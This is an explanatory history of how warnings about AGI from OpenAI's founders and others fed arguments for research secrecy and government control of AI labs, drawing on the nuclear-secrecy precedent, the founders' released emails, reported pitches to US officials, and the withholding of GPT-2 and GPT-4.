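# How AI companies' warnings about AGI were used to argue for secrecy and government control

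## What government control of AI can mean, and the nuclear precedent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Since 2015, founders and chief executives of companies trying to build it have said publicly that it could be catastrophic or even end the human species. The companies have cited that danger as a reason to keep research and models to themselves. Politicians, officials, former employees and critics have used the same warnings to argue that the state should license the companies, direct their work or own them.

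Key terms in this debate are used loosely, including AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines AGI as covering all cognitive areas, while other definitions require only most of them. A law or contract that takes effect when AGI arrives could bind years earlier under the less demanding definition. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field, though since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" more broadly, for AI of every kind. One feared route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's future even if people survive.

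A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has a copy and enough computers can run the model. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public, for example when an expensive license keeps out smaller rivals. Critics have often suspected the labs of wanting this.

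### Degrees of control

A government can gain control of a company in many ways short of buying it. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) sorts the United States' options into thirteen groups, each ranging from mild to severe. Those that matter most in the history of AGI warnings appear below, roughly from mildest to most severe.

A disclosure duty only gives officials information. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies training a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to notify the government of their plans, describe their precautions, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order never required any particular test. The Trump administration reversed the order in January 2025.

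Licensing reverses the default, so that a company may not proceed until the government agrees. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how such rules would fare in American courts, considers license requirements at three points: before training a model, before publishing its weights, and before selling access through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model while the weights stay on the company's machines. The company would have to show that its model was safe, much as a drug maker must do for the Food and Drug Administration.

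If the government has the power to block a release, a company can launch its model unless officials step in. They have to act fast, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. This arrangement also raises the question of who decides. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* found no clear answer for the mid-2026 case in which US officials restricted access to an Anthropic model; cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House seemed to have improvised one.

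A government can also gain influence over an AI company by owning shares in it. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke distinguish a minority holding of perhaps 10 to 25 percent, which brings some influence, from a "golden share", a special class of share that carries a veto over major decisions. A majority holding gives the government effective control of strategy while private investors keep the rest of the shares. They cite General Motors in 2009 as a precedent. The order of these measures is only approximate, because a small stake is weaker in practice than a license. Unlike safety rules, a stake also gives the public a claim on the profits.

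Compelled contracts rest on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts for national defense. A lab under such an order would keep its owners but could not refuse the contract. The act also covers the distribution of materials, services and facilities, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use that clause to reserve the computing power needed for frontier training for a government project, which would effectively ban such training elsewhere. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Biden's order used the same act for a much lighter measure, requiring companies to disclose information.

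In a single state project, officials decide which models to train, when to stop, and who may use the result. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. The companies can continue as contractors without the state owning them.

By nationalization, most people mean full ownership, which Cheng and Katzke call "total nationalization." The government takes over both ownership and control of a private company. It acquires the company's revenue, staff and ordinary commercial business along with control of the technology, and it has to pay for them. The American precedent in their list is Conrail, the freight railroad, in 1976.

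Cheng and Katzke argue that the United States will probably never reach total nationalization. They expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually uses many such levers to gain control over the direction, impact and applications of a private industry without taking full ownership of it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, American intelligence finds evidence in 2029 that China is developing swarms of autonomous combat drones. The US government responds with security clearances for AI researchers, limits on sharing research abroad, government seats on the labs' boards and permits for advanced chips. The labs remain privately owned but now work largely to the state's priorities. Cheng and Katzke forecast this general pattern of gradually tightening control but do not claim that the scenario itself is likely, and they say they do not recommend any of the measures. They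 expect total nationalization to remain a last resort because it would remove the competition that put American labs ahead, because companies worth more than $1 trillion each would fight it, and because lesser measures would usually give the government what it wanted.

A reader named Akash objected in the comments below the essay that these reasons treat AI as a normal technology, and that a government worried enough about superintelligence would find a way past the legal and economic obstacles. The reply was that controlling frontier AI doesn't require owning it, so a government might get the control it cares about and see little point in ownership. That seems right but incomplete. As Akash saw, how far the state goes depends on how frightened it is, and the labs' own leaders have been among the main people telling it to be frightened. By mid-2026, The Cairo Review judged that soft nationalization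 was already under way and that formal nationalization was not close.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, uses "soft" nationalization more narrowly, to mean only equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, and "hard" nationalization to mean outright ownership. It opposes both. Cheng and Katzke's wider sense is more useful because most of what governments have actually done to AI companies involves no shares.

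### Four kinds of secrecy

Secrecy also takes several forms, and people who argue for one often end up defending another. A lab may leave research unpublished so that competitors and the public do not learn how it got a result. Or it may publish the research but withhold the weights and sell access to the model through an API. The opposite policy, open weights, lets anyone run and change the model, including by training away its safeguards.

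Protection against theft requires locks, guards and computer security, even at a lab that publishes every paper it writes. Companies also most plausibly need the state's help with this kind of protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined foreign government without their own government's help.

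Under state classification, unlike all of these, the government decides what must stay secret, and a researcher who discloses it anyway commits a crime. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, but that a ban on publishing AI research in the United States would be a classic prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher turn to the law on nuclear research as a precedent.

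### From Szilard to the Atomic Energy Act

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, began to worry about atomic weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he realized that if a particle striking an atomic nucleus could release two more, and each of those struck another nucleus, the result would be a chain reaction of enormous power. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists working in this area share their results only with one another, in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), the fullest account of the campaign, leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought the chain reaction was unworkable, which it was as Szilard then conceived it. They also found scientific secrecy alien and suspected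 from his patents that he was after money.

In January 1939, Szilard, then in New York, learned that uranium fission had been discovered, which made the danger much less speculative. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard later explained that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

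In March 1939, experiments by Szilard and Fermi showed that fission releases neutrons, the particles that a chain reaction needs. Fermi opposed withholding the results but reluctantly accepted the majority's decision, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing its papers. Szilard's circle then devised a scheme to let scientists keep their results secret without losing credit for them. Scientists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who was first, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists agreed to support the scheme, but Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was doing the same experiments, refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared losing funding for nuclear power if others published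 first. The scheme collapsed in April. Joliot's team then published an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission, and within weeks scientists in Britain and Germany were writing to their governments about uranium.

Szilard kept asking the government for help. He and Albert Einstein prompted it to create a committee on uranium, which Szilard hoped would impose secrecy. At the committee's meeting of April 27, 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they felt the need; the government would do nothing. The scientists took up the suggestion, though Szilard had already held back his own paper on reactor design. Fermi lost his temper when asked to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use graphite, but he agreed to keep it secret. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld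 a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee of physicists to review every American paper on fission before publication, and within weeks it had ended open publication in the field.

The carbon measurement is the best evidence that secrecy made a difference. German scientists made the same measurement but got it wrong, so they gave up on graphite and spent the war short of the heavy water they tried to use instead. Weart thinks publishing the correct result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. However, the Germans made the mistake themselves, and secrecy only left it uncorrected.

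The government took control of atomic research in stages, and civilian scientists introduced some of the early controls. Quist (2002), in *Security Classification of Information*, traces compartmentalization, the rule that nobody should know more than their task requires, to the civilian science administrators who ran defense research from mid-1940. They adopted it partly to convince the armed forces that academics could keep a secret. The Army assumed responsibility for the bomb in June 1942, and under General Leslie Groves the Manhattan Project applied the rule to university and company employees as well as soldiers, with a strictness new to American science. Quist records that compartmentalization caused at least one significant delay and allegedly almost led to an uncontrolled chain reaction at the Oak Ridge uranium plant.

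After the war, Congress made the arrangement permanent with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. Anyone who had held such material was compensated. Using the material required a license, with exceptions such as research and medicine. The act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing the material. It thus combined most of the degrees of control described above, from reporting duties to outright ownership.

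The act defined as "restricted data" all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material for power. An early draft had tried to leave basic science free and control only the related technology, but according to Quist nobody could draw the line between them, and Congress controlled both. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it, and the government's only power is to release it. It is described as "born classified", though the phrase does not appear in the act. Even a private researcher using private money could produce restricted data and then have no right to possess it.

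The government has seldom had to enforce nuclear secrecy against private citizens. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies at the Atomic Energy Commission's request. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, refused a similar demand. The government won a preliminary injunction, then dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Congress loosened the government's monopoly on nuclear technology in 1954 so that industry could build power reactors, but it kept the rule that new knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret from the start.

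In October 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced a study of Szilard's efforts. MIRI's *New report* (2015) credits him with keeping many sensitive results out of print and probably with encouraging further secrecy. A decade later Mark and Scher quoted Fermi's remark that secrecy "was not started by generals" but by physicists, and presented the law of 1946 as a model for classifying AI research. Scientists did begin the secrecy, and the state then made it compulsory. Quist thinks the Manhattan Project made permanent control easier to introduce, because academic scientists who had worked on it objected less to peacetime restrictions than they would have before the war. But the physicists' secrecy was very different from the state's. Breit's plan was voluntary, and he had told journal editors that he expected to publish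 the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Under the act of 1946 only the Commission could release restricted data, and the maximum penalty for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States was death.

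## OpenAI's founding and its approach to US intelligence officials, 2015 to 2018

In early 2015 Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and advises start-ups, and had no AI company. He published two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence, roughly what others call superintelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman called its development "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

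Altman argued that a machine could be dangerous without being malevolent. A program pursues the goal its designers give it, and most goals could make use of resources that people are already using. A capable enough program might therefore wipe people out while caring little about them either way, much as people kill bacteria by washing their hands. Altman added that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted, which he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab. He recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He said self-improving software made it hard to tell whether the danger was ten years away or a hundred, and progress might look slow until it suddenly sped up.

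In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which appeared in the first week of March, Altman asked the US and all other governments to regulate the development of machine intelligence. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) noted that he usually found technology over-regulated. He wanted a new agency because he thought the technology industry no longer trusted the US government. Companies would periodically show the agency what their systems could do, though not how they did it. Past a certain point, the rules might restrict development to computers with no network connection, require a person to approve each round of self-improvement, and send parts of the code to outside reviewers. The first superintelligence would have to obey a rule against harming humanity, and it could look for rival systems but not act against them. Groups that complied would get plenty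 of research money, especially for safety.

Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such a rule into a machine, and he expected the other safeguards to catch only accidental errors. He was more confident that regulation would steer investment, because investors and large companies do not like breaking major laws. He also dismissed the fear that regulation would let another country develop the technology first, because American companies had a large head start.

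Altman's proposals amounted to a disclosure duty, safety rules and a subsidy. He did not ask for licensing or public ownership, and companies would have kept their trade secrets. But he wrote in a parenthesis that there was precedent for the state classifying privately developed knowledge that puts many lives at risk, citing SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. So the nuclear precedent was part of his thinking about AI before OpenAI existed. He thanked the people who read drafts, singling out Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

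Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, quotes Altman's remarks at a conference that spring. Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, though there would be great companies in the meantime. He also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. He had privately proposed starting his own AI project less than two weeks before Galef's report appeared.

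### A private Manhattan Project

The proposal is public because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and was one of OpenAI's main early funders, sued Altman and the company in 2024, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published others in its defense. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, posted on the forum LessWrong, collects both sets. Each side was trying to win a case, so the selection is hardly neutral, and some passages are still blacked out. On May 18, 2026, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The court did not decide what the founders had promised one another.

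On the evening of May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI" and thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up, and the project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation," according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, which reproduces the exchange from the court record.

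Altman borrowed the Manhattan Project's idea of gathering scarce talent around one urgent goal, but left out the government, which had funded and run the original. His email also fits poorly with his blog post from less than three months earlier, in which he hoped that regulation could "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys." In the email, he assumed that somebody would build the technology and offered to be one of the good guys.

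Even if nobody can stop AI, the case for adding a careful developer assumes that the extra competition will not make everybody less careful. Commenters on the LessWrong compilation disagreed about this. One blamed OpenAI for intensifying a race in which DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought, previously had no real competitor. Another doubted that it would be better for AGI to arrive five years later in the hands of people indifferent to humanity's long-term future. The emails cannot settle the question, but they show how quickly Musk came to see the work as a race. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped."

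By June 24, 2015, Altman had a fuller plan. The project would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", since a future in which many people held power seemed safest to him. It would start with seven to ten researchers. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide, and Altman suggested Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. They would keep discussing which work to publish and which to hold back.

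In the same email, Altman proposed waiting until the project was under way to release a public letter asking for regulation. He would then say that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk's name off the letter, and he expected more people to support the idea once it was out. Musk answered, "Agree on all." The letter does not come up again in the compiled emails. Had Altman released it on this schedule, he would have been asking for rules as the head of a laboratory subject to them, whereas in March he had asked as an outsider.

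In November, a few weeks before the launch, Altman described the planned bylaws to Musk. The board would have to approve the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The board would begin with Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher from Google, and would later elect two outsiders. The rule made danger a reason for secrecy before the organization had produced anything dangerous, and it left the decision to the organization's own directors, with no role for regulators. In his reply, Musk did not address the rule but said he thought the corporate structure should be independent of YC.

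### Why openness was to be temporary

OpenAI announced itself on December 11, 2015, with a promise that seemed at odds with secrecy and government control. In drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs, Musk and Altman wrote of spreading AI technology as broadly as possible. Altman wrote in his version that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and should not be concentrated in the hands of the few. Musk said the announcement's immediate purpose was "to attract top talent."

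Six days later, the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) attacked the idea with a parable about a "Model T nuke", an atomic bomb that anyone could build but that would usually blow up a hemisphere if its builder made a mistake. In the parable, the elites were pleased that no single country could now monopolize atomic weapons, so they sent instructions to every household in the world, and both hemispheres were destroyed within a week.

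On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is blacked out sent Musk the post and warned that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that the author was worried about a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it so fast that nobody has time to respond.

The argument is that if safe AI takes more work to build than unsafe AI, and a laboratory publishes everything it knows, an unscrupulous person with enough computers can use the results and skip the safety work. Normally other people would notice the dangerous system and contain it, perhaps with AI of their own. In a hard takeoff they would not get the chance, because the first system to cross the threshold would already be too far ahead to contain.

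Sutskever accepted this. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science." He thought sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes." Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

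He did not explain in his email how OpenAI would know that it was close enough to stop publishing, or who would decide. He also did not claim that openness made anyone safer in the meantime, though that was OpenAI's public argument for it. Brockman made that argument in March 2016, in answers he drafted for a fact checker at *Wired*. He wrote that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. He also wrote that OpenAI might later decide not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, so the founders were not hiding the possibility of secrecy from everyone.

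Brockman's two answers are hard to reconcile. If a balance among many roughly equal systems protects people, a laboratory that stops sharing as AGI approaches weakens that protection just when it begins to matter. If a hard takeoff is likely, the balance would not hold, and the safety case for openness was weak from the start. OpenAI's founders did not know how quickly AI would improve near human level, which determines which case is right, and they kept both options open.

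Two years later, in January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, gave Musk a commercial reason for secrecy. He said that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google, and that if it kept publishing it might only be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and run it on far more computers. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever. Karpathy and Sutskever reached the same conclusion about publishing for quite different reasons, so an outsider cannot easily tell which reason led an AI company to stop publishing.

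In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI was about to release. In it, OpenAI said it expected to publish less research in future because of "safety and security concerns", and to share more work on safety, policy and standards. The view Sutskever had expressed privately in 2016 was now official policy, and within a year OpenAI applied it to a language model called GPT-2.

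### China and a request for billions

Money became the founders' main problem in 2017. In June, Sutskever told Musk that the smallest computer cluster able to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July, he estimated that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware." OpenAI had 55 staff and 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and he wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible.

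On July 21 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed three steps. OpenAI would stay a research nonprofit until the end of 2017 and become a for-profit developer of AI and hardware in 2018. The last step was "Government project (when: ??)."

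The next lines are blacked out, so it isn't clear whether Brockman meant that the state would fund OpenAI, direct it or absorb it. Still, in the summer of 2017 he was telling Musk, OpenAI's main backer, that the work would end up under government control, or at least in partnership with the government, because of competition with China. OpenAI (2024) published the email to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, and its commentary mentions only the second step.

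Altman made a similar case to US intelligence officials that year, according to an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes their findings. Altman told the officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim in several meetings and promised proof but never provided it. Officials looked into the claim and found no sign of such a project. One of them told the magazine that it "was just being used as a sales pitch."

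This story comes from intelligence officials, and the one who gave the damning quotation is unnamed. The founders' released emails do not mention the meetings, although Brockman's three steps make a request for state money plausible. The quotation does not establish that Altman invented the Chinese program, as Futurism takes it to mean, and he may have been repeating a rumor he believed. China had announced a national AI plan that July, with goals in farming, manufacturing, security and surveillance. But that was a published industrial plan, very different from the secret crash program to build AGI that Altman cited when asking for billions.

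The pitch also reversed his position of 2015, when he had written that American companies were too far ahead for a little regulation to erase their lead. In both years he told the government that AGI was dangerous enough to need its attention. In 2015 he warned mainly about the machine itself and proposed rules that would slow some developers down, but by 2017 he was warning that China would have it first and proposing to speed OpenAI up. It is possible to hold both fears at once, but a government that speeds up development to beat China will find it difficult to impose rules that slow it down.

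Farrow and Marantz think Altman fitted the message to the audience. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview about their article, Marantz says Altman's Manhattan Project analogies always need an enemy, which is China when he is discussing national security and Google when he is discussing business. Marantz describes Altman's request for regulation as a "very good sales pitch", above all for recruiting, because the researchers best able to build advanced AI were among the people most afraid of it. This explains why the warnings were useful to Altman, but it does not show that he disbelieved them.

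### The countries plan

The article also describes a scheme known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan", which Futurism dates to 2017. Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser, had suggested ways to avoid an AI arms race, including an international body through which countries would cooperate on safety. Brockman reportedly suggested that OpenAI make money from the rivalry between the great powers instead, possibly by getting governments such as China's and Russia's to bid against each other. Hedley took Brockman's reasoning to be that this had worked for nuclear weapons and so could work for AI.

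PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who called the plan "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding" and said it "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous." In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if none had defected. Here, every government might prefer that nobody paid for an AGI race, but none could risk staying out while its rivals paid.

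The plan could work only if bidders believed the warning about AGI, because fear was supposed to make them bid. Hedley said his colleagues did not dispute that they might be discussing the most destructive technology ever invented, and were asking, in effect, what would happen if they sold it to Vladimir Putin. A junior researcher who heard the plan at a meeting remembered thinking it was completely insane. According to *The New Yorker*, the idea was popular with OpenAI's executives, who dropped it only after employees talked about resigning.

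OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous." It acknowledges that people "batted around" high-level ideas about frameworks that might encourage nations to cooperate, but says nobody took any such plan seriously. According to Marantz, one defense was that the company had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it.

The evidence about this plan is better than the evidence about the intelligence meetings. Hedley and Clark spoke under their own names, and the magazine says it reviewed documents from the time. Clark's account calls for some caution because he now works for Anthropic, a direct competitor, but it agrees with Hedley's. The former employees are more convincing than the denial on the central point, that senior people at OpenAI seriously considered using governments' fear of one another to raise money. It is much less certain how close OpenAI came to carrying out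 the plan. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), on the podcast of the legal site Lawfare, discusses the plan as a matter of national security.

The founders also used the fear of AGI in arguments with one another. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over the planned for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." They said that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. In the same email, they told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk broke off the talks within minutes and left the board in February 2018.

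Nobody in these exchanges suggested giving a government the control they did not trust one another with. By January 2018 Brockman was advising OpenAI to give officials "trusted, unbiased policy advice", because officials often mistrusted what companies told them. He listed this under "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. If the *New Yorker* account is right, some officials had by then heard Altman's story about China and asked him for proof.

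The danger of AGI had given the founders a reason to start a private laboratory and to ask the government to pay for it, but the government did not. The founders considered selling digital tokens to the public, and Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, but neither happened. In March 2019 Altman sent Musk the draft announcement of OpenAI LP, a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. In the draft, OpenAI said it expected to need many billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit. Private investors led by Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla funded the first round. In May 2026, AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion, and Dorothy Lund, a Columbia law professor, said that for-profit corporations were developing this technology and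 not "some government-led initiative."

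## Withholding GPT-2 and GPT-4: danger as a reason for company secrecy, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI still published most of its AI research when it released its Charter in April 2018. In the Charter, it said it expected to publish less in the future for reasons of safety and security, but it did not set a level of capability at which publication should stop or make anyone responsible for deciding. It also did not give competition as a reason, although Karpathy had warned Musk three months earlier that publishing might only help Google. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence what AGI did to society. This need to stay ahead gave it a reason not to publish, whatever it thought about safety.

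### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI first invoked the clause on February 14, 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

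The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. These harms were far less severe than the end of humanity, which Altman had written about in 2015, but OpenAI still quoted the Charter and said the decision might be an early case of what it had predicted in that clause. Jack Clark explained in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating them because AI had none.

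OpenAI admitted that some researchers could already reproduce the model. It hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. It also suggested that governments monitor the spread and capabilities of such systems more systematically, a very mild request compared with what came later.

In May the company replaced its refusal with a "staged release", publishing larger versions as it studied the smaller ones. According to OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), it released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Synced (2019) dates the last release to November 5. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions under agreements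 with OpenAI.

Some of the findings about GPT-2 were worrying. In a Cornell study that OpenAI described in August, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of the model that wrote propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company did not consider that accurate enough to rely on alone.

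Yet OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse." Its staff had monitored websites and forums known for disinformation and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but very few had plans and none seemed able to carry them out. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk to media attention after the first announcement, so the warning may have attracted some of the interest it was meant to prevent. They added that they could not see what skilled criminals or states were doing, and that several governments had experimented with the model.

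### Researchers who wanted to check

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported the day after the announcement that academics who worked on language had reacted largely negatively. Many thought the model was nothing special and suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity. Packt Hub collected some of their tweets. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Mark Riedl called the decision "a win-win-win for OpenAI" because the work was good, withholding it made it look more important while preventing anyone from replicating it, and the company got to talk about saving the world.

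Hugh Zhang made the fullest case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He separated destructive technologies, such as the atom bomb, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Society has to restrict access to a bomb, he argued, because knowing about it protects nobody from fallout. But a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do, so the best defense is to make it familiar. Zhang also argued that scientists must be able to check extraordinary claims. People believed OpenAI because of its earlier open work, he wrote, but others would lie, and without the code nobody could catch them. Zhang, who could not run the model himself, later corrected his article because he had judged GPT-2 partly on the wrong page of samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to the stories OpenAI had chosen to display.

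*OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, defended the company. It argued that the comparison with Photoshop failed because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

The delay was too short to test either view properly. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student in Munich decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modeling, published theirs that month. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models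 were the best tools for spotting their own output.

A full-size model of this kind had been public since August, and in November OpenAI still saw no sign of serious misuse. That suggests GPT-2 was less dangerous than the company had feared, at least when used by unskilled people. As Szilard had found with Joliot in 1939, one group's restraint worked only as long as every other capable group joined in.

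### GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI released no further language model with open weights until 2025. With GPT-4, it also stopped describing how it had built the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers exam results at length, including a score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and discusses the model's risks. But it omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing used, the training data and the training method. In 2019, OpenAI had published GPT-2's size and explained where its training text came from.

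OpenAI said it withheld technical details of GPT-4 because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." It said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh both concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, said more frankly that competition mattered more than safety. The Verge published Vincent's interview with him, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* (2023), the day after the announcement. Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to make, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but this would change as models became able to do great harm. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he replied, "We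 were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, it made no sense to open-source it, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

This admission was odd, because he had told Musk privately in 2016 that openness should be temporary. The view he now called mistaken had been OpenAI's public position more than his own.

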